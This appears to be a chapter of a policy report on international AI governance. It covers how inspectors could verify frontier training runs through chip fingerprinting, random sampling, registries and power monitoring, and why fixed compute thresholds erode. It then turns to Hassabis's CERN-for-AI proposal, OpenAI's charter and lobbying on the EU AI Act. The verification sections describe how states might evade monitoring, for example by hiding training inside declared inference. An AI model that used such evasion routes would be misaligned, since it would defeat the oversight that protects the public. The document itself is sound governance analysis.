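Klyman and Piliero grant that AI and nuclear technology have one fortunate similarity, since both need finite physical inputs. The largest AI models need advanced chips that only a few countries can make. Klyman and Piliero say the United States and China together account for more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power.

The supply chain is narrower still. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a study from the Existential Risk Observatory, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that frontier AI chips require. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines. Inspectors tracking chips from the start would have only a few factories to watch, and chips, unlike models, can't simply be copied.

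Suppose a treaty covered every training run above 10^26 operations, which by Shavit's figures is about 300 times what OpenAI used for GPT-3. Finishing a run of that size in 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, takes about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most 10^15 per second in the number format Shavit used. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so it is reasonable to assume that each delivers 40 percent of its peak, or 4 × 10^14. The run would then need about 32,000 chips.

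Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100s, or one kilowatt per chip, so the example needs 32 megawatts. Allowing 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the servers, networking and cooling raises this to 45 megawatts. The estimate depends heavily on the assumptions, and 13,000 chips would be enough if they ran at full speed. Under any of these assumptions, though, the developer needs thousands of chips and a power supply that is hard to hide.

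### How inspectors would check a training run

Shavit published the first detailed design of such a system in March 2023, two months before Altman mentioned the IAEA to the Senate. The design has three parts.

1. Each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory, at random moments so that the owner can't swap in innocent ones beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors check that this transcript would really have produced the fingerprints.
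3. Governments track chips from the factory, so that an owner can't train a model on chips that the inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors then visit a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used a share q of all the chips, and the inspectors check s of them, the chance that they miss every chip used in the run is (1 − q)^s. For a run that used 1 percent of the chips, a sample of about 230 gives a 90 percent chance of finding at least one, whether the total stock is a hundred thousand or ten million. Inspectors need a larger sample to find a small run in a large stock, because the run used a smaller share of the chips.

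Shavit estimated that catching any run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end, among ten million chips worldwide, would take about 232,000 checks a year. At 1,000 checks per inspector, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Catching a run the size of GPT-3 in an equally large stock would take about 2.4 million checks a year. A snapshot also cannot prove a violation until the run has passed the limit, so the design is guaranteed to catch only runs at least twice as large as the rule allows.

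Shavit acknowledged that manufacturers had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The chips are also used for other work, such as climate modelling, and since no reliable method could distinguish that from AI training, some chips would have to be exempt. Repeating a declared training run to check it would take as much computing power as the original, and developers would not want to hand over their data. The scheme needed a test that used less computing power and exposed less data, but none yet existed.

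Baker (2023) examined whether states would accept such checks and found the history fairly encouraging. Nearly all states had agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union had even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so disclosing the locations of data centres should be possible. He estimated that inspecting large-scale AI training in data centres would cost at most roughly what states already accept for non-proliferation. But he made all this conditional on researchers developing secure ways of checking chips, and on governments starting with a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later, as they had done with every strong nuclear one.

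By 2025 the list of methods was longer. Baker, Kulp and colleagues drew on 18 expert interviews and described six separate "layers", any of which might eventually reveal cheating:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that tap the network between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

They considered the methods that rely on people to be the closest to ready, because these need little new technology. They expected that a determined state could evade the chip features, network taps and sensors until researchers had made substantial progress.

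Work published in 2026 largely supports this division. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes on-site inspection of data centres and chip factories as "currently deployable", though visits take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Its highest level of assurance, which combines short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample chips and constant monitoring for deception, is not yet feasible.

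Chip registries are also fairly close. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, and seven included a register of where chips are. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examined methods they thought could be in use in about a year. These would check whether exported chips stay where they should, whether buyers are legitimate, and whether the chips are used for prohibited purposes. They designed the methods for American export controls, which Washington can enforce through its own companies. They thought the methods could also help monitor a treaty, but an international agency would need access to chips in the United States as well, and probably to those that China makes for itself.

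Technical checks on what a chip is doing remain at the research stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record the traffic into and out of a cluster so that both sides could examine it later, but the design is still schematic. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) belongs to a line of research that tries to recognise a chip's work from the electricity it draws. It uses recordings from Nvidia H200 chips, including some of training sessions hidden inside what the operator had declared as ordinary service to users, which is the deception an inspector would most need to detect.

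Whistleblowers could reveal what sensors cannot detect. Wasil credits Iranian whistleblowers with exposing their country's secret nuclear programme two decades ago. The method works best where people can speak without fear. Baker, Kulp and colleagues call its effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal they are. A small project in a closed state would be less likely to be exposed this way than one at an American company with thousands of employees who can change jobs.

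### Finding the chips that nobody declared

An inspectorate would have to monitor known data centres and also find any that a state had left out of its declaration. The second task is harder, and it is the one the IAEA failed at in Iraq. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for undeclared sites would fail first as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. They expect monitoring of known sites and new chips to work for longer, partly because an agency that has doubts about a known site can always cut its power.

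They rely on counts by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The sites it identified held only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belonged to small companies or to owners it could not identify. The 32,000 chips in the example above would be less than 1 percent of the 4.5 million.

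Epoch AI worked from public sources and concentrated on the largest sites, so an inspectorate that could demand sales records and receive tips from intelligence agencies should do better. But satellites reliably find data centres only above about 10 megawatts, and they may miss smaller ones, which look more like other buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves because finding rogue data centres looks so difficult. If a treaty brought every new chip under control, inspectors would have to search only for chips already in circulation when it began, and those would gradually become outdated.

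Koopmanschap and Barten left out consumer graphics cards and assessed only technical feasibility, setting aside the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems. Their conclusion that known sites are manageable therefore assumes that a government will let someone switch off its data centres, which no government has agreed to do.

### Why a fixed threshold wears out

A significant quantity of plutonium should still be about 8 kilograms in ten years, but the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the requirement shrinks by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the low end of that wide range, the worked example would soon be undetectable by satellite.

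| Training run | H100 chips needed | Power at 1 kW per chip | Power at 1.4 kW per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations in 90 days | 32,000 | 32 MW | 45 MW |
| The same run spread over a year | 7,900 | 8 MW | 11 MW |
| Same capability after a threefold efficiency gain, 90 days | 10,700 | 11 MW | 15 MW |
| Same capability after a sixtyfold gain, 90 days | 540 | 0.5 MW | 0.8 MW |

A developer can get close to the 10-megawatt limit just by waiting. Two years of gains at the slowest rate would cut the 90-day run to about 3,600 chips and 4 or 5 megawatts. To cover the same danger, the treaty would have to lower its threshold each year, bringing in more companies and universities each time. *The Closing Window* considers the extreme case in which a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, and controls based on compute would then probably be useless.

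*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), however, finds that many efficiency gains appear only at large scale, so developers at the frontier benefit far more than small ones. If so, a hidden project with a few hundred chips would not get the full improvement, and a treaty that limited the largest runs might also slow the discovery of better methods. This is a reason to expect the threshold to stay useful for longer, though not permanently, and perhaps to prefer the lower estimates.

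Computing power used after the initial training makes a threshold harder to define. Early thinking about thresholds mostly concerned pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also use a great deal of computing power for reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and for letting the finished model work longer on each question. A treaty would have to specify which of these it counts. Shavit's transcripts could show inspectors how much of a training run was reinforcement learning, but they would not cover what users do with the model later.

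*Beyond Training* (2026) describes this last stage as a loophole. A developer can train a model with fewer than 10^25 operations and still get frontier-level results by running it many times on the same problem, having it reason at length, or connecting it to tools. An agency could also try to watch for heavy use, but the computing power needed for such use falls over time too. The capability threshold Altman prefers avoids some of this trouble, and in 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure based on text prediction. Either would require inspectors to test the model itself, which again raises the question of which results should count as dangerous.

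How much this matters depends on what the treaty is for. Shavit expected the most worrying training runs to be those near the frontier, where new abilities first appear and society has had no time to adapt. If that is right, the threshold can rise with the frontier, and inspectors will always be looking for a few enormous projects. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model overtakes it. A treaty against that danger would need a threshold that keeps falling, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller projects.

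### Aviation, chemical weapons and the Baruch Plan

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which Guterres mentioned alongside the IAEA in July 2023, leaves most inspection to national governments. It was founded under the Chicago Convention of 1944, and its members agree on minimum standards. Each country's regulator certifies its own aircraft, airlines and pilots, and other countries recognise the certificates if they meet the standards. ICAO audits the regulators but can't ground an aircraft. If a country's oversight is poor, other members may refuse to let its airlines land.

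This would suit AI in one respect, because companies would deal with their own government and no foreign inspector would need to see a model's weights. Countries could refuse AI services from places with weak rules, or withhold chips from them. But aviation regulators base their standards on a long record of crashes and repairs, and AI has no such record for the dangers Altman had in mind. Airlines also have to land abroad to do international business, while a government could keep a dangerous model at home, without needing foreign certification, and still use it against other countries.

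Wasil compares the IAEA with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose inspectors can make a "challenge inspection" at 12 hours' notice. Short notice would be valuable for AI inspections because an operator can delete files or change what a cluster is doing much faster than a state can move a centrifuge hall. Like the IAEA, the organisation is weak when a great power objects. It suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked stronger measures in the Security Council.

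The most ambitious precedent predates the IAEA and failed. In March 1946 an American committee that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer concluded that inspectors alone could not keep atomic energy peaceful while each country ran its own programme, because much of the work was the same for power and for bombs. That June Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented the United Nations with a plan based on the committee's report. An international authority would own or manage all the dangerous activities, starting with uranium mines, and would license and inspect the rest. No country could use its veto to escape punishment for a violation. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

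The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up the veto. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it stalled in the Security Council. Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. A leading AI power would face the same refusal if it asked its rivals to accept inspectors while it kept its own best models. Baruch's authority would have done the dangerous work itself and barred everyone else from it, which is closer to a joint laboratory with a monopoly than to the IAEA that governments settled for ten years later.

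## Hassabis's call for a CERN-style research effort

Demis Hassabis has long wanted something for AI similar to Baruch's authority, which would have done the dangerous work itself. He thinks the world's best scientists should take the last steps to AGI together, in one careful research effort, instead of racing each other in rival companies. The idea, which he calls a CERN for AI, goes back to DeepMind's early years, and he first pursued it inside the company.

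### One team, with an owner

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and, according to a profile in Mint, envisioned it as a cross between Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, an online review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, he wanted this because he hoped to manage the risks of powerful AI by getting the best developers onto a single team.

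A developer with a rival just behind loses ground every week it stops to test a worrying system. If everyone capable of building AGI joined the same team, that pressure would disappear, and nobody would need a treaty or inspectors to slow the work down. But Hassabis's two precedents, Bell Labs and the Manhattan Project, were not much like CERN. Bell Labs belonged to a company, and the Manhattan Project worked in secret for one country's army, whereas CERN's convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results.

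The single team lasted until 2015. Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, attended a meeting of DeepMind's safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and heard DeepMind's plans. Musk then helped found OpenAI as a competitor. According to Mallaby, Hassabis was angry that the two men had used what they heard. The reviewer blames the egos that AI attracts, but also mentions a more substantial reason. Musk had reacted badly when Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity, and Google had owned DeepMind since 2014. People who distrust a project's owner won't join it, however good its scientists are, and a government invited into a joint laboratory would look just as hard at who controlled it.

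DeepMind's leaders saw the problem too, and spent years negotiating with Google for more independence. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the options they considered included a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by non-profit groups. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021. DeepMind's work would instead go before an ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives.

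Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The new unit's main product is Gemini, Google's rival to ChatGPT. In August 2026 he handed the daily running of the unit to Koray Kavukcuoglu and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reports that some engineers feared the "firewall" between DeepMind and its parent was breaking down. Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

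This history is the best available evidence on how Alphabet might respond to a real CERN for AI. In 2021 DeepMind asked for some legal distance from its owner and didn't get it, when its research brought in far less money than Gemini might now. An international laboratory would need much more legal distance than DeepMind requested. Alphabet might respond differently if several governments asked or a law compelled it, but Hassabis has never been in a position to offer DeepMind's participation himself.

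### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's founding had ended the single team, but in 2018 the company promised to help bring one back under certain conditions. In its charter, OpenAI said it was worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the specifics case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

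OpenAI's charter promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is ahead, and to assist it instead, is more concrete than anything Hassabis has proposed, since its trigger includes a probability and a time limit. It also needs no treaty. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether the rival was safety-conscious, whether it was ahead and how likely it was to succeed, and a company that wanted to continue could use any of these judgments as a reason. The charter also leaves "assisting" undefined, which could mean anything from lending a few researchers to handing over every chip. Google has published no matching promise, so it would be free to keep competing if OpenAI got there first.

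OpenAI took its charter seriously. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, appended it to his April 2018 testimony to a House subcommittee and told members that it "governs how we as an organization approach our mission" (Clark, 2018). The clause also survived the 2025 restructuring, which turned OpenAI's commercial arm into a public benefit corporation controlled by its nonprofit parent. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against the original restructuring plan, lists the commitment as retained, along with the rest of the charter.

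It became less clear in April 2026 whether the promise still stands. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, set out five principles for the company and did not repeat it. He instead expected "periods where we need to collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Under that wording, OpenAI would pause, cooperate and then continue its own project, whereas under the 2018 clause it would give up that project to help someone else's.

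Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may go too far, because OpenAI had not withdrawn the charter containing that promise and still had it on its website in mid-August 2026. In the new post, Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he didn't mention the charter. Anyone relying on the promise to step aside would therefore be relying on a clause that the chief executive left out when he restated what the company believes.

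OpenAI has never announced that a rival meets the charter's test. Hassabis told Mint that he now expects AGI within two to three years, close to the two years in the charter's trigger. But Google's best released model in August 2026 trailed those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese laboratory, according to figures that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis gave Fortune. OpenAI could reasonably argue that Google was not about to reach AGI first.

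### From an expert panel to the last steps

Hassabis put the idea to a wider public in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and then started the company Inflection, had just proposed a milder institution with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the mildest of the three models that Guterres had named that July. Their article, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), appeared on 19 October.

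Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published the fuller version eight days later as *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Its seven signatories included Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The panel would assess and validate the scientific evidence on AI safety and inform policymakers and the public, but it would not regulate companies.

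In an interview with *The Guardian*, summarised in IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*, Hassabis accepted an IPCC-like panel as a first step. He wanted it to be followed by an international equivalent of CERN for AI safety, and then by an equivalent of the IAEA. He compared the danger to climate change, where the world had taken too long to coordinate a response and was living with the consequences.

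Each step requires more from companies than the one before. A panel of experts needs their published results and perhaps some private data, a research laboratory needs people and computing power, and an inspectorate needs access to their buildings. Governments have taken only the first step. At the British summit they commissioned an international report on AI safety, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and in August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 members.

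In 2023, Hassabis's proposed CERN was a laboratory for safety research, much like the one Marcus had described to the Senate that May. By 2024, he was describing it as a place to build AGI. He said on Google DeepMind's podcast that year that he still thought a CERN for AI was the best path for the final few years of the AGI project, because it would improve safety. A company can send researchers to a safety laboratory and keep selling its products as before, but a joint AGI project would replace the company's own work on the technology it most wants to build.

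His advice on regulation in the same conversation was much more cautious. He wanted governments to update existing rules in fields such as health and transport, test frontier models, and perhaps add further regulation in a couple of years, when the risks were clearer. He may have seen no tension between light rules now and a joint project later, but a government that followed his advice would reach the final years with little practice in telling AI companies what to do.

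At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, Hassabis told Axios that rules for AI work only if most countries agree to them, and that "it seems to be very difficult for the world to do". The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement. He wanted governments, companies, academics and civil society all to take part, but had no specific plan for getting them to cooperate. In statements that February and April, he described the institutions in more detail, pairing the research hub with a body like the IAEA that would watch for unsafe projects elsewhere.

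At Davos in January 2026, the journalist Emily Chang asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause in building bigger models if every other company in the world were willing to join. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces his reply, "I think so." He said he had always dreamed that, as AGI came close, developers would collaborate and "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with philosophers, social scientists and economists helping to decide what people want from the technology. But he added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on some minimum standards.

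People worried about AI safety praised the answer online. Robert Wright, a journalist who writes the *Nonzero* newsletter, thought it was "a pretty easy thing to say", since nobody expects all the other companies to agree any time soon. That is fair, because Hassabis will probably never have to keep the promise. Still, he went somewhat further than Altman did in 2023, when Altman told Hawley that he did not want a pause set by the calendar. If a government did get the other companies to agree, it could hold Hassabis to his answer.

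By spring 2026, Hassabis was calling the joint effort the ideal but said competition had overtaken it. His next detailed proposal, that July, was for a US standards body to test frontier models, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*.

### The seven questions

Hassabis has never published the CERN idea as a plan, so the answers to the seven questions have to come from interviews.

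| Question | What Hassabis has said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Whoever takes the final steps to AGI | When the final steps begin |
| Who belongs? | The best minds in the world, with wide public involvement | Which states or companies would vote |
| What may it inspect? | Nothing itself; a separate body would monitor unsafe projects | The monitor's right of entry |
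| What may it stop? | No answer; he would back a pause that everyone joined | Who would call the pause |
| How does it find cheating? | Through the monitor | The monitor's methods |
| Who pays, and who hosts it? | No answer | Everything |
| What is the first step, and when? | In 2023, an expert panel; no date | How to get from the panel to the laboratory |

The proposal's most serious weakness is that it doesn't specify when the joint effort should begin. A company can always say that AGI is still a few steps off, and at Davos Hassabis spoke of a "threshold moment" without saying how anyone would recognise it. OpenAI's charter at least tried to define a starting point.

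In the 2024 podcast, Hassabis came closest to saying who would own the result. He wanted countries to work out safe designs together. Different people and countries could then each have their own system built to those designs, rather than everyone sharing a single AGI.

Letting members take the safe design home avoids a fight over one machine, but it depends on them keeping to that design. Fine-tuning could undo the safety measures, and a government might well want a version without them for its army. The monitor's work would therefore be hardest after the laboratory had succeeded.

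The laboratory also could not copy CERN's rule on publishing. Hassabis regards openness in science as nearly always good, but he makes an exception for technologies that can be turned to harm. In 2024 he expected open release to become dangerous within two to four years. Keeping results secret would make the laboratory harder to agree on than CERN was, because members would have to trust one another with material that none of them could publish.

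It is equally unclear what Google would contribute. Researchers would be easiest, since scientists often work temporarily in other laboratories and AI researchers already change employers freely. In June 2026 alone, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with Hassabis, left for Anthropic, and Noam Shazeer, a senior engineer, went to OpenAI. Chips would be harder to give up, because Google needs them to run services for paying customers. The weights of its best models would be hardest to give up, because Gemini earns money by being better than, or at least different from, what competitors sell.

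A company's willingness to share probably also depends on its place in the race. A company that is behind gains the leader's methods through pooling, while the leader gives up its advantage. Google led for part of 2025 but had lost the lead by the following August, so its interest in a joint project may have grown as its bargaining power shrank. OpenAI and Anthropic would also need a reason to agree, and neither has said it would hand its models to a laboratory run by others.

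Hassabis's reasoning also seems to require China's participation. He said in 2024 that an AI system deployed in China would not stay there, and at Davos he wanted the whole world to agree. But since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China to keep it from training the strongest models. A joint laboratory with Chinese members would give Chinese scientists access to those chips and, more importantly, to the knowledge of how to use them, so Washington would have to reverse its policy for those scientists. Without China, the laboratory would be an alliance against a competitor, and Hassabis warned in Paris that if the effort is not international, "you'll get nations competing".

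### More detailed designs

Researchers have filled in some of these gaps. DeepMind staff helped write one of the earliest attempts, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023), by Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues. One of the four possible institutions it described was an "AI Safety Project" modeled on CERN, which would give leading researchers and engineers computing power and access to advanced models to study how to make AI safe. The paper warned that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies building dangerous systems, and that those companies might not want to share their models.

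Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went much further that October, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would jointly support it, share the benefits fairly and enforce a moratorium on all other advanced development, though companies could still make narrower models. The three said they had not addressed whether governments would accept this or the detailed rules for enforcing the ban.

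MAGIC is explicit about whether companies may keep building frontier models alongside a joint laboratory, while Hassabis's interviews are vague. If they may, the laboratory has to race them, and its caution would be of little use because a less careful developer might finish first. If they must stop, governments need a worldwide ban and inspectors able to find hidden training runs. They would face all the difficulties with counting chips and falling thresholds again, and would also have to close down some of the world's most valuable projects. Hassabis seems to have recognised as early as October 2023 that a laboratory alone would not be enough, since he also wanted a monitor like the IAEA, but he didn't say that the monitor would shut down his own company's work.

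In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a blueprint for a laboratory that the European Union would lead in partnership with like-minded countries. The laboratory would aim to make AI more trustworthy and help Europe catch up. The think tank has estimated the cost at about €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, or €10 billion or more a year, which is roughly eight times what CERN's members pay now. The project would be expensive but possible, because a group of willing governments could start without the agreement of the United States or China. Without that agreement, however, it could not slow AI development elsewhere.

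European officials use "CERN for AI" to mean something different again. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, applied the comparison to a plan for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centres where companies and scientists would train their own models. The EU would direct €20 billion towards them. In one respect this is closer to the real CERN, where teams from many universities share a machine that none of them could afford alone. But unlike Hassabis's proposal, the plan would not bring developers together for the last steps to AGI, and it would probably add a few developers to the race.

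### The case against a joint laboratory

CERN succeeded partly because governments had to pool their money and expertise. As Chatham House points out, no single country could have supplied enough of either for its accelerators and detectors. CERN also became a model for organisations in molecular biology and astronomy. Frontier AI has not required such pooling, since several companies have built the most advanced models without a joint project. The argument for pooling AI research therefore has to rest on safety, and on whether a single laboratory would be more careful.

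Critics' most serious worry about a CERN-style AI project is that it would concentrate power. Whoever controls the only AGI might be able to outdo every other army, company and government. Altman now makes a similar argument, three years after he co-wrote an essay suggesting that governments might set up a joint project. In his April 2026 principles, he wrote that either a handful of companies will control superintelligence or people will hold power "in a decentralized way", and he prefers the second. On his personal blog the same month, Desmarais reports, he compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things. He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody has the ring.

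This view is convenient for OpenAI's chief executive, whose company sells access to AI. The worry is sound, but it also applies to the present arrangement. If one company wins the race, its managers will hold that power, and they answer to far fewer people than a council of states would. A joint laboratory would be an improvement only if its members had real votes and could check one another. CERN gives each state one vote, but it's hard to imagine the United States accepting the same vote as Estonia over a machine it considered decisive for its security. A laboratory in which two or three powers held vetoes would recreate the danger.

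Putting all the best work in one place would also give spies a single target. The Manhattan Project had tight military security, but one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, still passed details of the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. An international laboratory would have staff from many countries, some of whom might be more loyal to their own government than to the project. Model weights are also easier to steal than bomb parts. However, one site is easier to guard than ten, and the AI companies now hold their weights in commercial data centres that were never designed to keep out a determined state. I expect the risk of theft is a reason to build the laboratory carefully, and perhaps a weak reason not to build it.

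The loss of competition is harder to make up for. Rival companies find faults in one another's models and try different approaches to safety, so they don't all have to make the same mistake. If a single laboratory chose the wrong method for controlling AGI, nobody outside it might have the skill or equipment to notice. CERN partly addresses this problem by having separate teams check the same result. Two teams with different detectors looked for the Higgs boson at its largest accelerator, and both had found it by the time CERN announced the discovery in 2012. A joint AI laboratory could divide its staff in the same way, but it would have to split its computing power.

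Setting up such a laboratory would also take time, and Hassabis told Mint that he expects AGI within two to three years. CERN's founders needed 31 months to get from an interim council to a convention in force, and they were dealing with twelve mostly friendly governments and no company that stood to lose its main product. At that speed, a laboratory whose interim council met at the end of 2026 would legally exist in mid-2029.

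## What the companies asked of Brussels, the UN and California, 2023–2024

Governments were already writing rules for AI while Altman and Hassabis described the institutions they wanted. Between 2022 and 2024 the European Union negotiated its AI Act, a UN panel considered whether the world needed a new agency, and California's legislature passed a bill aimed at the largest models. OpenAI's essay had placed national rules between the companies' voluntary promises and an international agency. The companies' requests in these three places are therefore the best early evidence of whether they were working towards such an agency.

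### Brussels and the general-purpose model

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classified AI systems by use. Software that screens job applicants or marks exams was "high-risk", and its makers would have had to meet strict requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, because the same model can write a poem or rank job applicants. Lawmakers had to decide whether to treat the model itself as high-risk or only some of its uses.

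OpenAI took a side early. Three of its staff met Commission officials in Brussels for the first time in June 2022 and, according to the official record, worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk by default. That September the company sent officials a seven-page white paper. It stayed private until Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published it in TIME with records he had obtained through freedom of information requests. OpenAI wanted four main changes:

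- The Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 as high-risk in themselves.
- Lawmakers should drop an amendment that made a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for authentic human work. OpenAI thought the Act's labelling rules were enough.
- Developers should be able to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first going through a possibly lengthy official assessment.
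- Some uses in education and employment should be exempt, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person then checks.

The third request is hard to fault, since a regulator gains nothing by delaying a repair. The first request mattered most. Google and Microsoft had been lobbying in the same direction, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on companies that use AI for high-risk purposes rather than on the often larger companies that build general-purpose models.

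That argument is in tension with the call for an IAEA for AI. The agency Altman proposed would inspect the developers of powerful models, but if the law puts its main duties on the employer or school that uses a model, the developer has few obligations for an inspector to check. However, the high-risk category dealt with harms like unfair hiring, and a company can consider it unsuitable for general-purpose models while still wanting inspectors for a superintelligence.

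Altman took the dispute public on 24 May 2023, two days after OpenAI published its essay. On the sidelines of an event at University College London, he said the company had "a lot" of criticisms of the draft, mainly about the high-risk category, which might cover ChatGPT and GPT-4. He said OpenAI would try to comply, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, replied the next day that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (SiliconANGLE, 2023).

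By Friday Altman had retreated, tweeting that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave, according to DW. Reuters' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe* (2023) described this as the reversal of a threat. "Threat" is perhaps a little strong, since his remark was conditional and he had also called the law "not inherently flawed". He had told Reuters that he'd heard the draft was "going to get pulled back", so he probably expected to win changes and stay.

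He was largely right. The text that the European Parliament approved on 14 June no longer contained wording suggesting that general-purpose systems were inherently high-risk. It put "foundation models", powerful models trained on large quantities of data, into a separate category with fewer duties, such as assessing risks, preventing illegal output and disclosing the use of copyrighted training data. OpenAI told TIME that it had supported this category. The text also dropped the amendment on human-like content and added an exemption for systems that merely help people make decisions. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now thought this exemption "very much" met OpenAI's wishes.

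It is uncertain how much of this OpenAI caused. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for looser rules, and lawmakers had their own reasons not to call every chatbot high-risk. Leufer read the white paper as a request to "trust us to self-regulate", because OpenAI described its own safety measures at length and then resisted a law that would have made such measures compulsory. Perrigo also printed OpenAI's reply that policymakers had asked for its views and that the Act had changed greatly since.

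The June version was Parliament's position for talks with the member states, though TIME called it the final text. The two sides reached a deal in December 2023, and the law came into force in August 2024. It keeps general-purpose models in a separate category and adds a second tier for the most capable. Any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong in that tier. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Commission may evaluate such a model itself and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the market.

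The law gives a regional regulator most of the powers that OpenAI's essay had listed for an international authority. It also applies them to less capable models than the essay proposed. Outside researchers have estimated that training GPT-4 took roughly twice the threshold amount of computing power, so the law covers a model that the essay would have exempted.

The Brussels records give some support to the suspicion that talk of superintelligence served to shield current products from regulators. OpenAI tried to exempt models it had already built from the toughest rules, and the essay defended the same exemption. But the dates count against a deliberate plan. OpenAI sent its white paper eight months before the essay and two months before it released ChatGPT, so it already held its position on current models when it proposed the agency.

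### The UN's advisory body

The advisory board that Guterres launched in October 2023 could, under its terms of reference, make detailed recommendations on the "functions, form, and timelines" of an international agency for AI. It had 39 members from 33 countries, according to the UN. Its co-chairs were James Manyika, a senior Google executive, and Carme Artigas, who as a Spanish official led the member states' side in the final talks on the AI Act. The members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. All members served in a personal capacity, so their conclusions did not commit their employers.

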